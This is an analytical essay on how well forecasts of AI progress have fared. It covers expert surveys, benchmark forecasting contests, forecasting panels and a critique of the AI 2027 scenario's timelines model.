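The main survey before Grace's was Müller and Bostrom's, which covered four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at conferences on the theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025; first published in 2016) reports a median 50% year of 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most-cited authors.

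Later surveys went to everyone who had recently published at leading venues and whose address the organisers could find, which left them less room to choose people they knew.

| Fielded | Who was asked | Response rate | Answers used | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Four groups of experts | 31% | 170 | 2040 |
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 21% | 352 | 2061 |
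| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Authors at the same two conferences | 20% | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 (AI Impacts) | Authors at the same two conferences | 17% | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 (AI Impacts) | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 (AI Impacts) | Authors at the same six venues | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 |

The surveys also used three definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked only about most human professions. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. For their new respondents, Zhang and colleagues required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

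Outperforming the typical paid worker at 90 per cent of tasks is easier than outperforming every worker at all of them, so the 2019 date should have been earlier than the 2016 date. When both surveys were analysed in the same way, it was two years later. The 2019 respondents may have expected slower progress, which offset the effect of the easier definition. They may also have overlooked the exact definition and answered a vaguer question about when machines will be as good as people.

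### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has tested this directly. Besides asking when machines will be able to do every task, its surveys ask when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date given for full automation should therefore be no later than the date given for every task.

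| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so nobody had to contradict themselves. With hundreds of people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, so the wording must be responsible. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so wide, but thinks differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute.

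The questions just before the occupation question probably contribute to the difference. Respondents first estimate when several specific jobs will be automated and name one that would be among the last. Someone who has just been thinking about surgeons or novelists will probably be more cautious than someone who has only read the words "every task". Respondents might also think of roles where people prefer a human, such as priest or juror, but the survey tells them to ignore such cases and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

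Newspapers nearly always quote the date from the task question, not the one from the occupation question. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* acknowledges that leaving the occupation answers out of the headline makes it biased, and says the two questions ask about conceptually similar things. The 2024 survey could be quoted with equal accuracy to claim that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042, using the task answers, or around the end of the century, using the occupation answers.

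Answers also depend on whether people are given years and asked for probabilities or given probabilities and asked for years, although both questions ask for points on the same curve of probability over time. In the 2019 survey, timelines were 57% shorter when people were given probabilities. If the answers of people given years implied a 50% date 50 years away, people given probabilities would put it only about 21 years away. Grace and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction in 2016.

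Someone who knows that a town is 50 miles away will say 80 if asked in kilometres, but someone with no idea will guess a round number each time, and the guesses won't match. Many of the researchers' answers look more like the second person's. They had about a quarter of an hour for the whole survey, and only about 10% of the respondents in 2023 said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most of them are experts on some part of machine learning, and had probably not worked out a date before taking the survey.

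The answers can still have some value. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, but says the group as a whole may not be. Independent errors tend to cancel when enough people answer, but the error from a question's wording doesn't, because it pushes everyone who gets that question the same way. Asking ten times as many researchers would make the estimates of 2042 and 2098 more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

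### The people who don't reply

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not answer its survey. If their views differed from those of the people who did, the published forecast year could be badly wrong.

Grace has defended the 15% response rate of 2023 as normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. That is a fair reply to the criticism that the rate was unusually low, but a normal rate can still leave a biased sample, so her other evidence is more useful. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. About 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit because they disliked the questions.

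AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the population. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. In the 2019 survey, timelines were 49% shorter among people who had studied in Asia than among those who had studied in North America. Correcting for their lower participation would make the headline date earlier.

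Other gaps are harder to correct for. In 2019, the work of researchers who replied was cited slightly less than that of researchers who didn't, and those who replied were more likely to be academics. According to the 2024 survey paper, its sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Employees there have seen unreleased systems and might predict earlier dates, though they also have more to gain from optimism.

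Some people refuse to take part because of what they think of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined after reading the 2023 questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace answers that researchers who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction or something similarly severe, 5%, as the whole group. This is good evidence against the suspicion that worried people inflated the risk figures, but it doesn't test the predicted dates, and it can't include people who declined, such as Dietterich.

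### Why the date moved

A change in the number of years until a forecast date is easy to confuse with a change in the date itself. In 2016 the 50% year was 45 years away, and in 2022 it was 37 years away, which AI Impacts called a timeline about eight years shorter. But six years had passed, so the date had moved by only two, from 2061 to 2059. Similarly, the time remaining fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from researchers changing their minds.

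Nearly all of that drop came after the summer of 2022. The date fell by 12 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, and by another five in the next fourteen. The occupation date fell by 48 years in the first of these periods.

Researchers had new evidence to respond to, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, so new wording can't account for the drop. The list of venues grew from two to six in 2023, which might have brought in more optimistic people. The change in venues can't explain the further fall in 2024, when the list stayed the same, although a third fewer of the people contacted replied.

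Still, new evidence alone seems unlikely to explain the timing. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, could already write fluent text on almost any subject. Many of the people in the 2022 survey must have known about it, yet their combined forecast was almost the same as in 2016. Then a chatbot built on a closely related model became famous, and the forecast date moved earlier. GPT-4 was a real advance, so some of the change was presumably justified. Some of it may also have come from researchers finally paying attention to what they could have learned two years earlier, or noticing that the people around them had become more excited.

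Fisher and Severini cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that disposition and mood, more than technical disagreements, separate people who are hopeful about AI from people who fear it. He attributed his own fears partly to being "mildly depressed". Hinton was talking about whether AI will turn out well, but mood probably affects predictions about timing too.

Asking the same people again would help to separate these explanations, because the sample wouldn't change. Zhang and colleagues did this once, recontacting the 2016 respondents and matching 49 of them. Over about three years, this group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, so on average the date receded faster than time passed. With so few people the change could be chance, as the paper says, but it gives no sign of growing excitement. The researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% year still near 2060, even though their other forecasts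 were much earlier than the 2016 group's. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, when the 2016 group had said 2059. Evidence that moved the forecast for writing novels by 25 years might have been expected to move the forecast for every task, which includes writing novels, but it apparently didn't.

### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Nobody can score the forecasts for every task or every occupation yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, many with 50% years that have now passed. Eight of them have outcomes that are reasonably well documented:

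| Milestone | 50% year | What happened | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat human testers at all Atari games | About 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard 57 games in 2020 | Sooner |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 | Sooner |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do it by 2023 | Sooner |
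| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human scored 90 | Sooner |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | No robot had done so by then | Later |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | No robot had done so by then | Later |
| Beat the best human players at StarCraft | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019 but could still lose to the best | Disputed |
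| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Very good in widely used languages, with no agreed test for the rest | Disputed |

Four milestones came sooner than forecast, two came later, and two are disputed. Each forecast is the year by which the researchers gave a milestone a 50% chance of being reached. If they were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their forecast year and half after. Four early and two late is compatible with good calibration.

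There are also too few cases to conclude much, and including the Putnam result makes the forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, because a milestone forecast for 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if it came early. Without the Putnam result, the count is three against two. Even so, an error of about 25 years on a difficult mathematics competition is hard to dismiss.

The milestones that came earlier than predicted involve text, code or games on a screen, while the two that came late require handling physical objects. Researchers surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about LEGO than those surveyed in 2016, so their forecasts for that task moved in the wrong direction. Forecasts for human-level AI combine both kinds of task, and a definition that requires "every task" is not met until machines can do the last one.

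### Is scaling enough?

The AAAI's *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which forecasts of AGI's arrival date don't cover. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

A researcher may expect scaling to fail and still expect somebody to find what is missing within five years, so the figure does not imply a distant date, though sceptics often quote it as if it did. The question also left respondents to decide what counted as a current approach. Companies have since changed much of how they train models, and reasonable people could disagree about whether those changes were more scaling or something new.

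From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% expected superintelligence to need a breakthrough.

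Yet 22.3% of the same people said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% said AGI was here or at most five years away, while 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold both views. Most of them may simply expect the breakthrough to come soon, which would make the two views consistent.

The answers of the 23 people who think that AGI exists are harder to explain. Only 20 people in the whole poll said that current methods are enough to build it, so at least three respondents think AGI exists but didn't say that current methods suffice. Three people are not many, but they are another sign that some of these answers were given without much thought.

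The poll's definition is also easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task". It requires a broad range of intellectual work at the level of a well-trained person, including work the system wasn't originally trained to do, and it doesn't mention physical work. Because different people answered a different question, the gap between "within five years" and 2042 doesn't show that researchers changed their minds after 2024.

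### A date with a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has built a panel that should avoid some of these problems. According to its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel will question AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Because it follows the same people, it can show whether individuals change their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys can't.

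*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reported a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both years assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%.

Because the 2050 date is conditional, somebody with exactly those views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. Their unconditional chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%, and that must happen after 2050. Comparing 2050 with AI Impacts' 2042 without mentioning the condition makes the two groups look closer than they are.

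They also differ in a surprising direction. The panel's definition is demanding, since it requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it excludes physical work such as laundry and plumbing. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, yet its date is earlier. The panel's date is closer to the one AI Impacts gets when it asks about occupations, as the panel's definition does. That may be a coincidence, or the wording may have the same effect in both surveys.

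The panel itself is supposed to judge later whether AGI has arrived. This gives the question a resolution criterion, but it means that respondents are forecasting one another's opinions as well as the technology. The distinction led to an error in how the institute presented the answers to one such question when it introduced the panel. A critic writing as titotal found the error, and the institute revised its report. The date could arrive early without any new ability if the panellists loosen their idea of AGI as they get used to better machines, or keep receding if they tighten it after each success.

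## How have forecasts of measurable AI progress fared?

A forecast such as "The best model will score at least 50% on this exam by 30 June 2022" is easy to check because it includes a date, a number and a published test. People who disagree about everything else in AI can still agree on whether it came true, and the result comes soon enough for forecasters to learn from it.

Forecasts with near dates also produce many results, which are needed to measure calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. Nobody can measure the calibration of human-level AI forecasts this way, because human-level AI will arrive at most once.

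Forecasts also get less reliable the further ahead the event is. A 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but over a horizon of less than a year.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that clear-cut tournament questions don't reflect how messy real situations are. A forecaster can be good at predicting an AI's exam scores without knowing what a high score will change.

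### The contest that turned on one day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and correctly classify images altered to fool them.

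The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video recognition, but slower than they expected on resistance to altered images.

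The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, and Google released the result on the day the question closed. Until then the best score had been about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They were still wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of that size, but how far off they were depended on when Google published.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The contest's website limited how much uncertainty they could express, but one of them, Eli Lifland, thought he would very likely have put 50.3% outside his range even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without the limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety gave about a 75% chance that the field would still be below 50.3% in 2026, four years after it actually reached that level.

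Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse, but he had no registered predictions from them to prove it. He then registered his own predictions for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), and MMLU reached 86.4%, slightly above it (66th percentile). He ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and above the other groups he compared. He was scoring his own forecasts, and he admits that two questions are very few.

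The rules of the test also mattered. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. The contest didn't allow calculators, because a program that can try a thousand numbers doesn't need to solve the problem the way a student would. A forecasting question that didn't say whether calculators were allowed would have had two defensible answers.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organizers encouraged them to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute that ran the tournament graded the participants, which is better than having them grade themselves.

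The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group of forecasters assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems performed at that level in July 2025.

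We can score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so they score (1 − 0.023)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.95. The domain experts gave it 8.6% and score (1 − 0.086)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.84.

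| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 each time, so both groups did badly on these four, though the experts did better on each.

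### Why one surprise settles little

The olympiad result alone does not show that the experts understood AI better. A forecaster who gives each of 43 events a 2.3% chance expects about one of them to happen, and the olympiad result may have been that one.

If the two groups had each repeated their forecast on a series of similar questions, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074 each time the event failed to happen, a tiny advantage for the superforecasters. It would take 18 such results to reverse the advantage of about 0.12 that the experts gained from the olympiad. The experts' probability was therefore better if such events happen more often than about once in 18, and the superforecasters' was better if they are rarer, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

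The other three questions add less evidence than they seem to, because the same thing could have caused all four errors. If language models improved unexpectedly fast between 2022 and 2025, scores on all these tests would rise together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how someone could exploit this kind of correlation in a contest about American politics. A forecaster who picks one candidate in an evenly balanced presidential election, and bases every other prediction on that candidate winning, has a 50% chance of looking brilliant. Likewise, someone in 2022 who believed that progress in all technology was about to speed up would have done very well on the AI questions without knowing anything about AI.

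That person would have done badly on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only about AI. Part of the AI experts' success may therefore reflect ordinary enthusiasm for their own subject.

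Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups comfortably beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

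The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears to take seriously, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those fears. The next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

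### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the end-of-year values of several measures, and 421 responded. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published a review of the results.

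| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
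| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting figures include results from OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open, so some people had based their forecasts on lower figures. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, apparently because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing results that might make their models look dangerous. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had lowered the scores, but OpenAI later audited the test and found serious flaws in about a sixth of it, which makes that explanation more plausible.

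Some forecasts were careless. The best possible average score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, and a few people predicted more than that.

They also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Nobody could score the question on persuasion because it depended on a category that OpenAI removed from its framework in April.

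People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but not by enough to rule out chance. The lack of a clear difference makes sense, because two people can agree that a test score will reach 80% and disagree about how much the test has to do with replacing workers.

The survey's graders had ties to one side of the larger debate. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the review with AI Digest and Epoch AI. The project's members are well known for expecting human-level AI soon. The benchmark results are public, so these ties affect the choice of questions more than the grades.

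### The expert panel's first results

Newer results come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that answers questions every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

In late 2025 the panel predicted AI scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on questions from the third quarter of 2025. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

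That result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Only two of the problems GPT-5.2 solved were new to all models. The improvement was real, but on a test this small each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points.

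The panel made a similar forecast in spring 2026 about the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts, with a horizon of eight hours by 2028 rather than 2030.

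These early results make the panel look more pessimistic than it is, because until December a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved wrong only if it is too low. The olympiad question has the same problem, because only an early success could have proved a forecast of "gold in 2030" wrong in 2025. The tournament's benchmark questions and the survey for 2025 don't have this problem, because they were scored on dates chosen in advance.

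Wording matters even in short-term surveys. The error that titotal found concerned a question about "rapid" AI progress. The panel had forecast the percentage of panellists who would choose "rapid" in 2030, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes this from the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would put the probability at 0% and the percentage of panellists at 25%.

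### Forecasts about forecasting

The election forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would match top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Silver expected it in 10 to 15 years and Cowen in one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. If so, Cowen's forecast was right and Silver's was much too late.

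"Parity" here means that there was no statistically detectable difference between the two groups. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, accepts the result and says he has changed his mind since the year before, although he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. By contrast, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that its forecasters led and that few of the long-range questions had resolved.

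Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common even if the two teams were equally good. It was also unclear here which team was better, even after a whole season of questions, which is another reason not to rank forecasters by one olympiad.

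### What AI 2027 predicted

The most detailed recent forecast of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It describes, a few months at a time, how a fictional American company automates its own research. By March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of its best software engineers faster and more cheaply. Copies of it speed up AI research, which leads to better AI researchers and, by the end of the year, an AI far more capable than any person. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company and the government slow down and keep control; in the other, they race with China and the AI kills nearly everyone.

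The scenario describes one path that its authors thought plausible, and not all of them expected AGI in 2027. According to Epoch AI, Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 when he discussed it in public. But people can check the scenario's accuracy because it included many numbers with dates.

AI 2027 used two methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder. The first started from METR's time horizon, set a task length at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and calculated how long repeated doubling would take to reach it. The second estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as working with huge codebases and getting little feedback. Both allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way. A separate model estimated how fast progress would be afterwards, starting from a guess that a superhuman coder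 would make research about five times as fast.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known criticism came from titotal in June 2025 and mainly targeted the first method. In one version of that method, which the authors weighted heavily, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05. The total after *n* doublings is 50 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months, which is below 50 for any number of doublings. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after about four years.

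| Doublings needed | Five months each | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

If the AI systems of 2025 had been able to handle only tasks a thousand times shorter, a difference of about ten doublings, this version of the model would have predicted the superhuman coder just 11 months later. If the tasks had been a million times shorter, the delay would have been 15 months. The forecast hardly changes when its main evidence changes that much, so it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Critics also found that the authors had shown the public a curve that their model did not produce.

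Lifland, who had worked on the timelines model, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model and its description. He and his colleagues still defended the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. They argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. They also argued that if AI ever does better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies shortening each doubling by 10% rather than 3%. With 3%, the horizon in the example would become infinite after about 14 years instead of four.

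The project later replaced the model with one that used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, an Automated Coder would require, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026 the project revised the model again to include revenue and uplift (how much AI speeds up the people who use it). The authors said that they felt somewhat more confident and that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

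### The authors mark their scenario

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It concluded that progress on the quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The project was grading its own work and chose what to count and how to average it, but the result was unfavourable to it.

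Some of the scenario's predictions can be checked against other people's figures. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still 80.9% at the end of the year. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, which agents had passed by December. If all progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028. That would be a year late, a small error compared with those of earlier predictions in this field. But this calculation assumes that the scenario will stay too fast by the same proportion as in its first nine months.

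*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their AI timelines later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. An unsigned summary, The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, gives the later dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and perhaps 2034 for superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026, the project shortened its timelines once more after a report by METR.

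Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought this last change was in the right direction, but put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the project did. He also complained that many people were only now reacting to things they could have known months earlier. Forecasters who move their date later and then earlier within two years may be following the evidence closely, but it is hard to be sure their current date will last any longer.

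The writer Ramez Naam makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the *AI 2027* scenario with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He thinks the gap is widening. He also says that the forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate", and that they had to use benchmarks because nobody had published better data. His evidence covers only a few months and includes little from Anthropic, and records of use depend partly on which tasks employees choose to give AI. But such records are closer to what *AI 2027* was about than scores on isolated problems are.

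### Were benchmarks early and everything else late?

Public predictions about work look much worse than forecasts of test scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. It had settled five by September 2026 and marked only one, the olympiad gold medal, as a success. The four it marked as failures were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average ones, so these results don't show how well forecasters do in general.

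In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress, and that AI experts had too, but by less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and he thought that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. He counted his own forecasts from March 2025 among those that were too slow. He had argued then that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his underestimates also support his larger view.

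Todd and the ledger agree more than their conclusions suggest. A leader who promises something in six months and delivers it in 15 months fails on the ledger's scale, but that forecast was still closer than a superforecaster's estimate of ten years.

Progress on physical tasks has been slower. By Brooks's reckoning, none of the self-driving predictions in his chart due by the end of 2025 had come true. Laundry-folding robots, which researchers surveyed in 2016 expected by about 2022, were also late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the same survey, judged the forecasts for its 32 milestones "just right" on the whole, but a set of forecasts can look well calibrated when some milestones arrive early, such as essay writing, and others late, such as laundry folding.

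AI may also be progressing more slowly in office work than on tests. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had come third in the survey for 2025, made ten predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored her predictions in August, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

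Mathematics was well ahead. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, and others had settled more than a dozen open questions, although critics doubted that they could write the papers properly. An AI had also finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

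Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may have been better calibrated than that suggests. They implied that about five of the ten tasks, four easy and one hard, would succeed by the end of the year. She judged that three easy tasks and arguably one hard one had succeeded by mid-August, so her forecasts would be close to well calibrated if one or two more followed.

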